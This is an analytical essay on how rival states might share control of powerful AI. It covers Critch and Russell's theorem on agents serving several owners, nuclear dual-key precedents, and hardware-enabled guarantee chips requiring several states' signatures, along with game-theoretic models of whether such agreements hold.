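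Most of the experiments also keep the same agents throughout, however they perform, whereas in practice users would replace agents that lose. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) simulated this pressure in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, using strategies written by three language models. Simulated users copied the agents that earned more, and in larger groups selfish strategies came to dominate and everyone did worse. Huynh and colleagues found that the result depends on how the population mixes. Within a single group of six, copying the highest earners favoured the model that contributed least. In a larger population with randomly mixed groups, it favoured a model that contributed exactly its share, as long as the risk was moderate or high. Users may therefore replace an agent that respects a rule with one that doesn't, even if the rule benefits everyone.

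These experiments don't include shifts in power. In repeated Snowdrift, winning one round doesn't change the payoffs in the next, so an agent can safely yield now and insist later. With a powerful AI system, the party that gets its way today may use the system to become stronger before the next dispute. In one of the games Willis and colleagues used, past choices do affect later rounds, because players draw on a common stock that runs out if they take too much. But the shortage affects everyone, and no player gains the strength to stop the others from taking their turn.

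## One AI built to serve two owners who disagree

Two states that share an AI system could agree beforehand on how it will decide between them and then let it run, rather than settle each dispute as it comes up. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, asked what two owners should agree on if they have different goals and different beliefs about the world. They call each owner a principal, meaning a party on whose behalf an agent acts. The agent can be anything that follows a policy, such as a robot, a company or an online service. A policy is a plan for what to do after anything the agent might observe.

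Critch and Russell look for policies that are Pareto-optimal when each owner judges them in advance and by its own beliefs.

### Owners who share the same beliefs

The economist John Harsanyi had already solved the problem for owners who agree about the facts. Each owner gets a fixed weight, and the agent chooses whatever gives the largest expected total,

E[w_A · U_A + w_B · U_B],

where U_A and U_B are the owners' utilities (numbers for how much each values an outcome) and the weights w_A and w_B add up to 1. In Critch and Russell's version of Harsanyi's theorem, a policy for owners with the same beliefs is Pareto-optimal exactly when it maximises such a sum for some pair of weights. The owners then have only the weights to bargain over. In a podcast interview with Filan (2020), Critch said that many methods of combining preferences that had once seemed different to him turned out to be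 weighted sums.

### Betting on a cake

Owners who disagree about the facts can do better than they could under any fixed weights. In Critch and Russell's example, Alice and Bob jointly own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values no cake at 0, half at 20 and the whole cake at 30. The cake will be red or green, and neither cares which. Alice is 90% sure it will be red, Bob is 90% sure it will be green, and each knows what the other thinks.

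An even split gives each of them 20. Suppose instead that the robot gives the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green. Alice and Bob each expect 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 0 = 27, so both prefer the bet.

A robot with fixed weights can't make this bet. If Alice's weight is w and Bob's is 1−w, giving Alice the whole cake scores 30w, splitting it scores 20, and giving it all to Bob scores 30(1−w). Whatever the cake's colour, the robot gives Alice everything if w is above two thirds, gives Bob everything if w is below one third, and splits the cake if w is in between. If w is exactly one third or two thirds, two options tie and the robot could use the colour to choose between them, but one owner would still expect no more than 20.

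### Weights that follow the evidence

Critch and Russell's main theorem gives the form that every Pareto-optimal policy must take. After a history h of observations and actions, the agent chooses the action a that maximises

w_A · P_A(h) · E_A[U_A | h, a] + w_B · P_B(h) · E_B[U_B | h, a].

Here P_A(h) is the probability Alice gave in advance to the observations in h, given the agent's actions. E_A[U_A | h, a] is the utility Alice would expect from action a, using her beliefs updated on h. The terms for Bob work the same way. The agent multiplies each owner's starting weight by the probability that owner gave to what happened, and it uses each owner's own beliefs to judge what would serve that owner.

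The proof starts from the fact that the agent can choose between policies by lottery, so the set of expected-utility pairs it can offer the two owners is convex, meaning it has no dents. Every point on the outer edge of this set maximises a weighted sum of the owners' expected utilities. Each owner's expected utility is an average over possible observations, weighted by that owner's probabilities, so the best action after each observation depends on each owner's starting weight times the probability that owner gave the observation.

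In the cake example, suppose the weights start at 0.5 each and the cake is red. Alice's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Rescaled to add up to 1, they are 0.9 and 0.1. Alice's weight is above two thirds, so she gets the whole cake. If the cake is green, the weights are reversed and Bob gets it. If the owners have the same beliefs, every observation multiplies both weights by the same factor, so their ratio never changes and the method reduces to Harsanyi's rule.

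Milder disagreement may have no effect at first, but small differences accumulate. If Alice were only 60% sure of red and Bob only 60% sure of green, the weights would move to 0.6 and 0.4 and the robot would still split the cake. Suppose the robot first sees other cakes from the same bakery, and the owners keep those 60% figures for each one. Two red cakes in a row raise Alice's weight to 0.69, which is enough for the robot to give her all of the next cake if it has to allocate it without seeing its colour. Ten in a row raise her weight to 0.98.

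### The worse predictor gives way

Under this rule, the owner who predicted worse yields. The colour, like a coin toss, has nothing to do with who wants or deserves the cake more. But a coin toss for the whole cake would be worth only 15 to each owner, less than an even split. The bet is worth 27 to each because both are confident of winning.

As the agent learns which owner predicts better, it also gives more weight to that owner's wishes. Critch (2017) noted in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, an earlier version of the work, that the mathematics is the same as if a hidden coin had decided both how the world works and whose wishes ought to count, though he called the coin a fiction. Good predictions about a cake, or about a rival's missile programme, are no evidence that the predictor's interests matter more.

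In *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) built a small agent that follows the rule as it moves around a grid representing a frozen lake. One owner wanted it to reach goal 1 and believed that every move would succeed. The other wanted it to reach goal 2 and believed that it would slip on 20% of its moves. On a lake that wasn't slippery, the agent first headed for goal 2, then turned towards goal 1 after eight successful moves. The first owner had been certain of those eight successes, while the second owner's beliefs implied a probability of 0.8⁸, or about 17%. The odds had therefore shifted by a factor of about six in the first owner's favour.

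On a slippery lake, the agent slipped on its first move. The first owner had given slipping a probability of zero, so that owner's weight fell to zero, and no later success could restore it. An owner that is certain of anything risks losing all its influence in a single step.

The experiment demonstrates the rule on a very small problem and provides no evidence about how real owners would react. Despite the paper's title, the agent doesn't learn by trial and error, because the owners supply their models of the world in advance. One referee objected to the title for this reason in the reviews that the machine learning conference NIPS (2018) published with the paper.

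### Why the loser wants to leave

Bob signed gladly, expecting 27. Once the robot sees a red cake, Bob can expect nothing. He may accept that he was wrong about the colour, or think he was right to expect green and was unlucky. Either way, he would now prefer almost any other arrangement.

Desai and colleagues measured this change in their grid world. At each step they ran 100 simulations to estimate what the losing owner, still trusting its own model, would expect from then on. On the non-slippery lake, the second owner's estimate held up until the agent turned away from goal 2, then dropped sharply. On the slippery lake, the first owner knew after one move that the agent would never reach goal 1. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that a losing party may be tempted to end the cooperation. Critch and Russell say such bets could make contracts more attractive, provided the parties still uphold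 them once the bets are settled.

The theorem assumes the owners choose a policy and then have no further influence, so it doesn't explain why they would abide by it. If Bob can unplug the robot or take it home, he has a strong reason to do so when he sees red, unless something stops him, such as hardware that needs both owners' signatures. Critch and Russell leave owners who keep some active control to future work, but two governments sharing a system would almost certainly keep some.

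One way to keep the loser from leaving is to limit what it can lose. In *Efficient Algorithms for Planning with Participation Constraints*, Zhang, Cheng and Conitzer (2022) give an efficient method for finding a planner's best policy when another party will quit as soon as it expects a net loss from continuing. Their problem has one party in charge rather than two joint owners, but the same constraint can be added to the cake example. Suppose either owner can leave after seeing the colour and get something worth 10. The robot could then toss a coin between giving the winner everything and splitting the cake, and hand over the cake at once. The loser would expect 10, just enough to stay, and the winner 25. In advance, each would expect 0.9 × 25 + 0.1 × 10 = 23.5, so the right to leave halves the gain they expected from betting. If leaving were worth 20, no bet would be possible.

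A long-lived agent makes the problem worse, because an owner who predicts poorly loses more weight with each observation. Eventually that owner still owns half of the agent, but it works almost entirely for the other owner. This is close to the permanent exclusion that Grafen thought would make animals fight. The owners could agree on a minimum weight for each, but in the cake example any minimum above one third rules out the bet.

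Filan objected in the interview that stock markets also reward people with better predictions, yet are stable. Critch answered that there have been revolts against them, such as Occupy Wall Street. Filan also pointed out that an investor who knows little can buy an index fund. A joint owner can do something roughly similar by reporting the same beliefs as its partner, which keeps the weights fixed. But the agent will then use the partner's beliefs to judge what is good for both owners.

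### Pretending to know less

The agent needs to know what its owners believe, and they may not tell it the truth. Suppose that Bob reports honestly but Alice, who is still 90% sure of red, claims to have no idea and reports 50%. The starting weights are equal. If the cake is red, her weight becomes 0.5/(0.5 + 0.1), or 83%, and she gets all of it. If it is green, Bob's weight becomes 0.9/(0.5 + 0.9), or 64%, just short of two thirds, and the robot splits the cake. Alice has kept her winnings and halved Bob's. By their true beliefs, the owners can expect the following amounts, with Alice's first:

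| | Bob is honest | Bob claims 50% |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice is honest** | 27, 27 | 18, 29 |
| **Alice claims 50%** | 29, 18 | 20, 20 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Whatever Bob does, Alice gains by pretending not to know, and the same is true of Bob. If both pretend, they return to the even split and lose the whole advantage of betting.

An owner can cheat under this rule by feigning doubt. If Alice pretends to be less sure than she is, she stakes less on her own prediction while Bob still stakes as much on his. One of the NIPS referees thought the rule would eliminate cheating, because owners benefit from supplying a model that fits what the agent observes. The referee was right that feigned confidence is dangerous, since an owner who claims to be sure of something false will lose weight in the agent's decisions.

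It works so well here because the robot's choice changes only at certain weights. The forum post *Superrational Agents Kelly Bet Influence!* points out that, under the theorem, the weights move as though each owner were betting its influence by the Kelly rule, a formula for how much of one's money to stake on a bet. A selfish owner wouldn't bet like that, because it would care a lot about the few changes in weight that reverse the agent's choice and not at all about the rest. The post concludes that the bets make sense for the owners as a group but not necessarily for each of them.

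Critch had already listed honest reporting among the problems he left open, and the same difficulty arises with preferences. Kikuchi and Koriyama (2023), in *A General Impossibility Theorem on Pareto Efficiency and Bayesian Incentive Compatibility*, proved that under fairly general conditions only a dictatorship can be Pareto-efficient in advance and also give everyone a reason to report their preferences honestly when the others do. Under any other efficient rule, people gain by exaggerating how much they like their favourite option and dislike the worst one. The theorem doesn't cover beliefs, which a shared agent also needs to know.

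Owners might reveal more through what they do. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) considers people who first act for themselves while a robot watches, after which the robot tries to maximise their total payoff. Misleading the robot means making choices that are bad for oneself, which reduces the incentive to do it. A second paper, by Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020), found that people's work reveals their preferences straightforwardly if they earn a large enough share of the rewards through their own actions. Owners of a very powerful AI would probably not meet this condition, because they would want the AI for what they couldn't achieve themselves. An owner who takes a small loss now to mislead it could also gain a lot later.

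### Choosing the starting weights

The theorem also doesn't determine the starting weights. Critch pointed out that a policy that serves Alice and ignores Bob is Pareto-optimal, though Bob would never agree to it. The owners still have to bargain over the weights, perhaps using Nash's formula, and the outcome will depend partly on what each would get without a deal. Critch expected owners to exaggerate how good their alternatives were to get a higher starting weight.

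In the cake example, the exact weights matter little. Any starting weight for Alice between about 18% and 82% leads to the same bet, and she and Bob each expect 27. Between 82% and 95%, she gets the whole cake if it is red and half if it is green, so she expects 29 and Bob 18. Above 95%, she always gets everything. Two states could therefore argue for months over a 50–50 or 60–40 split without changing anything the agent did. But they might not know that in advance, and if the agent had many decisions to make, a small change in the weights would probably alter some of them.

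### Agreement that rests on a mistake

Alice and Bob can't both be right about the cake. If the true chance of red is p, the bet gives Alice 30p on average and Bob 30(1−p). For both to do better than the 20 they would each get from an even split, p would have to be above two thirds and also below one third. So whatever p is, the bet is worse than an even split for at least one of them, and for both if red and green are equally likely.

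Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014), in *No‐Betting‐Pareto Dominance*, argue that such agreements deserve less respect than ordinary trades. Tastes can't be wrong, so two people who trade because their tastes differ aren't making a mistake, but if they trade because their beliefs conflict, at least one of them may be. Gilboa and colleagues would count a trade as an improvement only if a single set of beliefs could justify it for everyone involved, and no value of p does that for the cake bet.

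Mongin (2015) goes further in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, written in 1997. He argues that when people prefer the same thing for conflicting reasons, their agreement doesn't oblige anyone else to favour it, even if they are all perfectly rational. The obituary *Philippe Mongin* gives the example of two sides that agree to go to war because each is confident of winning.

One defense of betting comes from *Regulation based on differences in beliefs*, which considers a regulator who wants to stop trades that rest only on conflicting beliefs. The paper sets three conditions. The regulator should never object to a trade between people with identical beliefs. If it accepts several unrelated trades of this kind one by one, it should accept them together. If it accepts two unrelated trades together, it should accept each alone. The only policy that meets all three conditions is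 to allow every trade. A ban on bets therefore has to violate at least one condition, though someone worried about a bet over control of powerful AI might happily accept that.

Mongin's argument is about what an outside observer should favour, and two states may sign such a deal whatever an observer thinks. But Critch himself doesn't recommend the deal. He told Filan that he regards the theorem partly as a negative result. He thought the theorem was unlikely to do great harm, but that if it did, the most likely way would be through people eagerly agreeing to the formula and some of them losing badly because their beliefs were wrong. He would prefer the owners to share information first.

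Sharing information could also remove the disagreement that the theorem depends on. Critch and Russell assume that the owners know the policy and each other's beliefs and still disagree. Aumann proved that people cannot disagree if they began with the same probabilities and have common knowledge of each other's current ones. Critch thinks that people from different cultures begin with different probabilities. But he also doubts that they ever fully know what they disagree about, because longer conversation usually turns up a confusion or a fact that only one side had. His doubt is sensible for human arguments, but it counts against his own theorem's assumption. If Alice discovers that Bob has seen the baker's order book, she should change her mind about the colour instead of betting against him.

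### Sharing instead of racing

Critch and Russell want to make joint ownership attractive because two nations that can't agree on what a shared AI system should do may each build their own, and a race would leave both with less time to make their systems safe. Critch told Filan that Pareto optimality matters here because neither side knows exactly how good the other's alternative is, so any avoidable waste in the joint plan could make the other side walk away. For example, an owner with an alternative worth 22 would refuse an even split of the cake worth 20 but accept the bet worth 27.

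This argument is weaker if the owners also disagree about who would win the race. If Alice and Bob were each 90% sure of winning a fight for the whole cake, each would expect 27 from fighting, minus the losses from the fight, so the bet would be better only by the amount of those losses. States that are overconfident about their forecasts may well be overconfident about their laboratories too, so their disagreement can make racing attractive as well as sharing.

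Another NIPS referee doubted that people would insist on Pareto optimality, since they often prefer a fair arrangement to an efficient one that favours the other side. The referee also thought owners might be unwilling or unable to state their beliefs precisely enough for the method to work. Both objections seem stronger for governments than for individuals. A government's beliefs about a rival are often secret, and its officials disagree among themselves. It would also have to explain to voters why an AI they had helped pay for now served another country.

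Little work has gone into closing these gaps. Critch told Filan in December 2020 that individual researchers were interested in the theorem but no whole group had taken it up. Critch and Russell suggest smaller uses, such as an office assistant for a team or a security system that several companies share, and these look more realistic. A company that loses influence over a shared security system can buy another one, and its partners can offer it better terms if they want it to stay.

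## Chips that need the signatures of several states

A joint owner that loses out can abandon an agreement unless something physical stops it. Governments faced this problem with nuclear weapons long before AI. A plan for rivals to share control of the weapons failed within months, but two allies used a pair of keys to share control of a missile force for about four years.

### Two nuclear precedents

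In early 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. State Department advisers proposed giving the dangerous parts of nuclear technology to a United Nations authority, which would spread its plants across several countries so that no state would be badly exposed if the arrangement collapsed. Bernard Baruch, the financier who represented the United States on the UN's Atomic Energy Commission, made the plan tougher and presented it on 14 June, telling the delegates that they had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Williams 2005).

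*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) compares Baruch's terms with the Soviet reply. Baruch wanted a survey of Soviet nuclear resources first, while the United States could keep making bombs and would give them up only at the end. He also wanted to abolish the great powers' Security Council veto on atomic matters, so that no violator could block its own punishment. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that the United States first destroy its bombs, within three months of the treaty taking effect, and that the veto stay. In December ten members of the commission voted for Baruch's plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which the other governments understood as a veto.

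The dispute about who would disarm first was a commitment problem. If the Soviet Union had revealed its mines and plants, it could not have made them secret again, and the United States could still have halted the process and kept its bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto". They think the argument over the formal veto mattered much less, and Henry Wallace, the American Secretary of Commerce, thought so at the time. If a state broke the treaty, the others could respond as they liked, even with war, regardless of the Security Council's rules.

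Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better terms would have saved the plan. Stalin was committed to building his own bomb, and inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would have looked to Moscow like a threat to its survival. They warn that this is a single case and that evidence from the Soviet side is limited.

The allied arrangement covered Thor, an American missile that the Royal Air Force operated from British bases between 1959 and 1963. According to Kirtland Air Force Base's *This week in history US and UK declared Thor IRBMs operational*, British crews manned the 60 missiles and American personnel maintained the warheads. A British key started the missile and an American officer's key armed the warhead, so neither government could launch an armed missile without the other. With the two keys a launch took 15 minutes, whereas keeping all the warheads at one base would have meant waiting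 up to 57 hours for the missiles to be ready.

The two governments also had a written procedure, the Murphy–Dean Agreement of June 1958, which set out how they would consult before using American nuclear forces based in Britain or British forces with American warheads. *A matter of joint decision* (Jones, 2024) traces the agreement's origins.

Under a dual key, the government that wants to fire yields to the one that does not. This suited the Thor missiles because both governments almost always wanted them to stay on the ground. The owners of an AI data centre want it to run every day, so if they require two signatures, they also have to decide what happens when one is missing.

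### A processor beside the AI chip

In April 2025, researchers published a design for such a rule in reports for the British research agency ARIA. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes the device, called a flexHEG. A second chip, the guarantee processor, sits between the AI chip and the outside world and can read everything that passes in or out. A sealed enclosure surrounds both chips. If the enclosure detects tampering, it erases the secret keys inside, and states could also have it disable the AI chip permanently.

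The guarantee processor can do two jobs. The first is to verify what the chip has done by signing a statement, such as "this model took less than a given amount of computation to train". Many processors can combine their records into one statement without revealing the exact amount of computation or how the model works. This would ease a difficulty that Zaidi and Dafoe identify in the events of 1946, when inspectors could not have learned enough to reassure one side without learning too much for the safety of the other.

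The processor can also enforce a set of rules by blocking any computation that breaks them, such as a training run above a certain size whose model has not passed a safety test.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, work out how several states could control those rules together. Each state would hold a secret key for signing files. During assembly, the manufacturer would load the matching public keys, which can check signatures but not produce them, into every guarantee processor. The processor would install new rules only if the file had all the required signatures, so no state could change the rules by itself, even for chips in its own data centres.

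A state that can make its own chips could still leave the agreement by producing some without the device. But that would take time, and the other states could respond while its stock of new chips was still small.

### What happens when a signature is missing

Suppose three parties, called approvers, hold keys for signing changes to the chips' rules. They are the rival states A and B and a bloc of smaller states that share a key. Aarne and Petrie suggest the shared key to give smaller states a reason to join. A drafts rules that lower the limit on training runs. In the basic design every approver must sign new rules, so if B refuses, A's draft fails.

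Each rule set also has an expiry date, three months ahead in Aarne and Petrie's example. If the device's clock reaches that date before the owner has installed a valid successor, the chip locks. Without expiry dates, an owner who disliked a new rule could keep the old one. The approvers choose the period each time. Aarne and Petrie suggest about a month for the first versions, so that engineers can correct faults quickly, and longer periods once the software is stable.

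Requiring every state to sign each renewal is dangerous when permissions expire. If A insists on its own draft and B won't sign it, every chip under the agreement stops on the same day. Each renewal would then be a game of chicken, with each state holding out in the hope that the other gives in before the deadline.

Aarne and Petrie therefore add an extension, which prolongs the existing rules and needs only some of the approvers, such as a majority. With three approvers the outcomes are:

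| What the approvers sign | Result |
|---|---|
| All three sign the new rules | The new rules replace the old ones |
| At least two sign an extension | The old rules continue for another period |
| Neither | The rules lapse and the chips lock |

Under the extension, a state that wants to change the rules yields to any approver that prefers the existing ones, provided that a majority would rather keep the old rules than let them lapse. The approver blocks the change by withholding its signature. Nobody has to persuade A to accept defeat, because A's chips will not install the draft without that signature.

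After a lapse, the chips could fall back on a baseline, a restrictive rule set that always permits some work, instead of stopping completely. The baseline might allow any computation on a small enough cluster of chips, along with models that the approvers have already declared safe. Aarne and Petrie compare it to a bill of rights, because no later majority could take these uses away. They warn that a baseline would be very hard to include in early versions of the device.

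A baseline should make lapses more common, because each approver has less to fear from holding out if a lapse merely slows research for a few weeks. States would have to choose between rare disasters and frequent inconvenience, and they would probably accept the inconvenience for computers that run hospitals or power grids.

### Counting votes

States could also drop unanimity and let any k of n votes change the rules. If three votes out of five are enough, two opponents cannot stop a change because the other three can pass it, so blocking takes three votes. In general, blocking takes n − k + 1 votes. Aarne and Petrie write n − k, which is one too few.

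Each major state would probably insist on enough votes to block a new rule by itself. Otherwise the others could pass a rule that slowed down a type of chip used mainly by one country, or that forced the leading developer to share its technology. Weighted votes can give the major states this power without giving it to every state. Suppose three major states have two votes each, three smaller states have one each, and a new rule needs eight of the nine votes. Any two votes can then block a rule, so a major state can do it alone but a smaller state needs another state to join it.

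Aarne and Petrie think some states might accept a system in which the others could outvote them, if those states are uncertain enough about who would end up in the minority. The Center on Long-Term Risk makes the same argument for settling rules early. The argument would be hard to apply to AI chips now, because everyone can see which countries lead.

Extensions need a threshold too. If m of n approvers can extend the old rules, it takes n − m + 1 to block an extension. With three approvers and a majority rule, both numbers are two, so any two can refuse to extend the rules until the third gives them what they want.

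Suppose A and B own many older chips without the device, while the bloc depends entirely on chips that have it. A lapse would harm A and B by 1 unit each and the bloc by 10. If A and B demand a concession that would harm the bloc by 6, the bloc is better off agreeing. If the bloc had a reserve of older chips and a lapse would harm it by only 3, it would refuse. Who yields depends on the relative harm, so this is coercion, even though all three accepted the voting rule beforehand and nobody has broken it.

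Lowering the threshold would protect the bloc, but if a single signature could extend the old rules, an approver could agree to stricter ones and still prolong the looser ones for itself. If extending the rules takes m of n approvers, preventing an extension takes n − m + 1. These two numbers always add up to n + 1, so for a given n, making one kind of abuse harder makes the other easier. More approvers would help with both. With five approvers and a majority rule, either abuse takes three. But more approvers also make it slower to agree on anything new.

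Aarne and Petrie note that some people might want a few approvers to have this hostage-taking power, because those approvers could use it to make the others share the benefits of AI or accept more safety.

### Whose caution prevails

Requiring unanimity also lets the most risk-tolerant approver set the level of caution for everyone. Suppose A would accept a limit on some kind of training if it thought the chance of a catastrophe was above 1%, the bloc if it was above 5%, and B only if it was above 20%. If new evidence convinces all three that the chance is 10%, A and the bloc sign, but B does not, and training continues. Adding a fourth approver could raise the 20% threshold for passing the limit but couldn't lower it.

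This holds when the rules start out permissive and the approvers are deciding whether to tighten them. If the rules start out strict, unanimity has the opposite effect. Aarne and Petrie describe a case in which a serious accident convinces governments to ban all large computations and then permit them one type at a time. Each permission would need every signature, so A, the most cautious approver, would decide how fast the rules loosened. The starting rules could therefore matter more than the voting system, and states that expect to disagree about risk have good reason to fight over what the starting rules are.

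Abolishing extensions would also give control to the most cautious approver, because any approver could then stop the whole industry by withholding its signature. Aarne and Petrie take this option seriously, reasoning that a technology that could endanger everyone should perhaps need everyone's consent. They find it more plausible if it applies only to chips used for research, so that a dispute wouldn't shut down systems the public depends on.

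### Leverage without using the veto

A veto can also help a state that has fallen behind in AI. In the simplest version that Aarne and Petrie describe, each bloc could disable much of the other's AI computing by declining to renew an operating licence, a signed permission that the chips need to keep running. A narrower veto would cover only new kinds of training run or much larger deployments, but it would be harder to build. Aarne and Petrie expect states to use such a veto rarely. It is meant to let lagging states bargain for a slower pace or a share of the technology, and they see it as a milder form of the threat to sabotage a rival's AI projects.

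Nash's bargaining formula shows how a state could benefit from a veto without using it. Suppose A leads and plans a training run that would be worth 10 to A and would leave B worse off by 2. If B has no veto, A goes ahead and B loses 2. If B has a veto, failure to agree means no run and 0 for each. Suppose A offers B technology worth x in return for its consent, and giving it up leaves A worse off by x. A then ends up with 10 − x and B with x − 2. Under Nash's formula, they agree on the x that makes the product of these two amounts largest, which is 6, and each ends up with 4. This leaves B better off by 6 than it would be without a veto.

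The threat is believable in this example because B would be better off blocking the run than allowing it without getting anything in return. If the run would help B by 1 even without a deal, B would lose that 1 by vetoing it, and A might reasonably refuse a deal, expecting B not to carry out the threat.

Aarne and Petrie expect lagging states to press for guarantees early, while they still have military and economic strength to bargain with. Leading states would prefer to offer a narrower promise, such as not building weapons that would undermine other countries' nuclear deterrents. Any promise from a state that is growing stronger faces the commitment problem. A signature requirement helps only while A depends on the chips in its data centres, because those chips would still need B's key.

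States could also set up the licences to protect each other. If a licence from any one major state were enough to keep a chip running, all of them would have to agree before shutting down anyone's chips.

### Would both sides keep the agreement?

Aarne and Petrie test this with a simple model of two rival powers. Each can keep the agreement or secretly break it to get ahead. Once the other side finds out, it abandons the agreement too, and they race until one of them wins or a catastrophe ruins both.

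Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each side. Winning the race is worth W. Losing it is worth 0, and so is a catastrophe, which happens with probability r. If there is no catastrophe, the side that broke the agreement first wins with probability p. It can therefore expect

W × (1 − r) × p,

and the other side can expect W × (1 − r) × (1 − p). Neither side gains by breaking the agreement as long as the first amount is below 1, which means that p must be below 1/(W(1 − r)).

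If r is above 1 − 1/W, even certain victory would not justify a breach. (Aarne and Petrie print this limit as 1/W, which does not follow from their own condition.) Some values show how much depends on W:

| Value of winning (W) | Risk of catastrophe (r) | The agreement holds if p is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 10% | 74% |
| 1.5 | 5% | 70% |
| 2 | 10% | 56% |
| 2 | 33% | 75% |
| 5 | 10% | 22% |

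Aarne and Petrie's main example is the top row. They get the 10% partly from a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, whose median estimate of the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction was 5% or more. They raise the figure because a race without any agreement would be more dangerous and could also cause lesser disasters, such as a great-power war. But the model depends on the risk that governments perceive, and a survey of researchers is weak evidence of that.

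The value of W is even less certain. Aarne and Petrie say that a state that valued territory and resources in simple proportion would put it between 2 and 10, while a state content with its present position would put it near 1. They settle on at most 1.5 as a reasonable middle value. (Their main text has "≥1.5", but the argument requires an upper limit.) With W at 5, the agreement would fail unless the risk of catastrophe was above 60%, even if breaking it first gave no advantage and each side had an even chance of winning the race. A government that expects AI to settle the balance of power permanently could easily put W that high.

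### Fast detection and mutual suspicion

In the model, an agreement that physically enforces its rules may be less stable than one that only checks compliance. If the chips only verify, a side that detects a breach can drop its own restraint at once, so p stays close to one half. But if the chips enforce the rules, a state that found a way around them would be free while its rival's chips still obeyed, and p could be much higher. With W at 1.5 and r at 10%, a breach is worth 0.74 if p is 55% and 1.08 if p is 80%. A state gets 1 by keeping its word, so of these two cases, it gains from a breach only when p is 80%.

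Aarne and Petrie therefore think an agreement based on verification would probably last longer. But if it collapsed, both sides would have large amounts of unrestricted computing power ready for a reckless race. They think enforcement would be safer if a few hours of rule-breaking could bring lasting dominance, because detection would then come too late. In 2025 they did not find this scenario particularly plausible.

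The condition for stability assumes that each side trusts the other to comply. The model can be extended to estimate how much suspicion the agreement could withstand, by assuming that if both sides break it at the same moment, each has an even chance of winning. If W is still 1.5, r is 10% and p is 55%, a state does better to comply as long as it thinks the chance that its rival is cheating is below 79%. If p is 70%, which is still within Aarne and Petrie's limit, the figure falls to 17%. A state that complies while its rival cheats loses much more in that case, so even moderate suspicion gives each side a reason to break the agreement first. Fast detection therefore both deters cheating and reduces what a state loses by trusting its rival wrongly.

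Getting both sides to join may be harder than keeping them in, because one will usually be ahead. Aarne and Petrie say that a leader with an 80% chance of winning might still join. With the values in their main example, however, it would not, because racing would give it a payoff of 1.08, more than joining would. It would join only if it put the risk of catastrophe above about 17% or received something extra. The laggard could make the concessions they suggest and still do better than by racing, which would give it only 0.27.

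Aarne and Petrie list several limitations of the model. It treats defeat by a rival as no better than extinction, though most governments would surely prefer defeat. If losing the race were worth 0.3 instead of 0, the limit on p in the main example would fall from 74% to about 68%. The model also leaves out minor violations, such as a refused inspection, and the possibility that a winner slows down to reduce the danger once it is far ahead. Aarne and Petrie expect their general conclusions to hold despite these complications. The table gives some reason to doubt this, since a change in W that nobody could measure can reverse the answer.

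### Hardware that a rival can trust

A state won't accept rules enforced by a device if it suspects that its rival has built a backdoor into the device. Existing security chips might be good enough at first, but companies design them quickly and for lower stakes. Aarne and Petrie consider two other approaches.

One option is for the two sides to design the chip jointly. Engineers from each side would have to justify every choice to the other, which would make it harder to hide a deliberate weakness. This matters most for the enclosure, because physical protection is less developed than cryptography and nobody can prove mathematically that a seal will hold.

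The other design suits states that can't work together. Each bloc would make its own guarantee processor to the same specification, and every device would contain one of each. The device would lock if their outputs ever differed, so neither bloc could secretly loosen the rules through its own processor. As in the Thor arrangement, either bloc's processor could stop the device, but neither could run it alone. Countries outside both blocs could trust the device as long as they believed the two would not collude. The cost might rise from 5% to 10% of the chip's price.

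The blocs would still have to trust the enclosure around both processors. Aarne and Petrie suggest placing one bloc's enclosure inside the other's, or having each bloc build the enclosures for its rival's chips, since it would want the enclosures to be strong.

Factories would need watching too. Aarne and Petrie propose stationing observers from each major bloc on site and randomly assigning finished devices to test centres and customers. Inspectors would also examine about one device in a thousand in detail. If a batch contained 1,000 altered devices, the chance of catching at least one would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%. With 5,000 it would be over 99%. Sampling is therefore a good defence against someone altering enough devices to train a large model, but a weaker one against smaller numbers, so Aarne and Petrie combine it with the other measures. They would publish the whole procedure, since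 the states most likely to attack the system would know how it worked anyway.

### Objections

Chips without the device are an obvious weakness, and large numbers already exist. To track them, Aarne and Petrie propose a census, a register of data centres, random visits and help from intelligence agencies. They concede that nobody could prove a government had no secret data centre. They would probably exempt consumer graphics cards, which are harder to gather into large clusters unnoticed. Petrie and colleagues accept that the system could govern only the most demanding AI work and that some smaller projects would always escape it.

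The signatures cannot settle which chips need the device. A state with its own factories could decide that a new chip fell below the threshold and make it without the device, and no cryptographic key could prevent this. States would have to keep renegotiating the threshold through ordinary diplomacy. They would also need an agreement to keep using the chips, which can enforce a rule about computation only where they are installed.

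Many of the rules states care about are also too vague to encode. A chip can count operations, but it cannot detect whether someone searching a program for security flaws means to repair or exploit them, because the computation is the same. Engineers would struggle to write a rule that future rules must not disadvantage any particular state, although a state nervous about giving its approval would want that promise most. Aarne and Petrie suggest that chips block a few clearly dangerous kinds of training and that states share test results about the rest. Decisions about the rest would then depend on judgement and on how much pressure states could put on each other.

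Governments could also abuse a system that controls the world's most powerful computers. Requiring several signatures protects states from each other, but it does less to protect people whose governments all want the same restriction. Aarne and Petrie would keep enforcement off personal devices and use the baseline to guarantee some free computing, though they think early versions might have to leave the baseline out.

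### How close the technology is

Parts of the design build on products that companies already sell. Petrie and colleagues point to confidential computing, which encrypts data while a chip is using it and lets the chip prove how it is configured. They hoped that American export controls and demand for better security would push companies to extend these features, and that governments would later adopt the result for international agreements. The missing parts are harder to develop, and include an enclosure that could resist a determined government and reliable methods for describing a computation spread over thousands of chips. In 2025 Petrie and colleagues thought developing them could take several years, and urged governments to begin well before they needed the chips.

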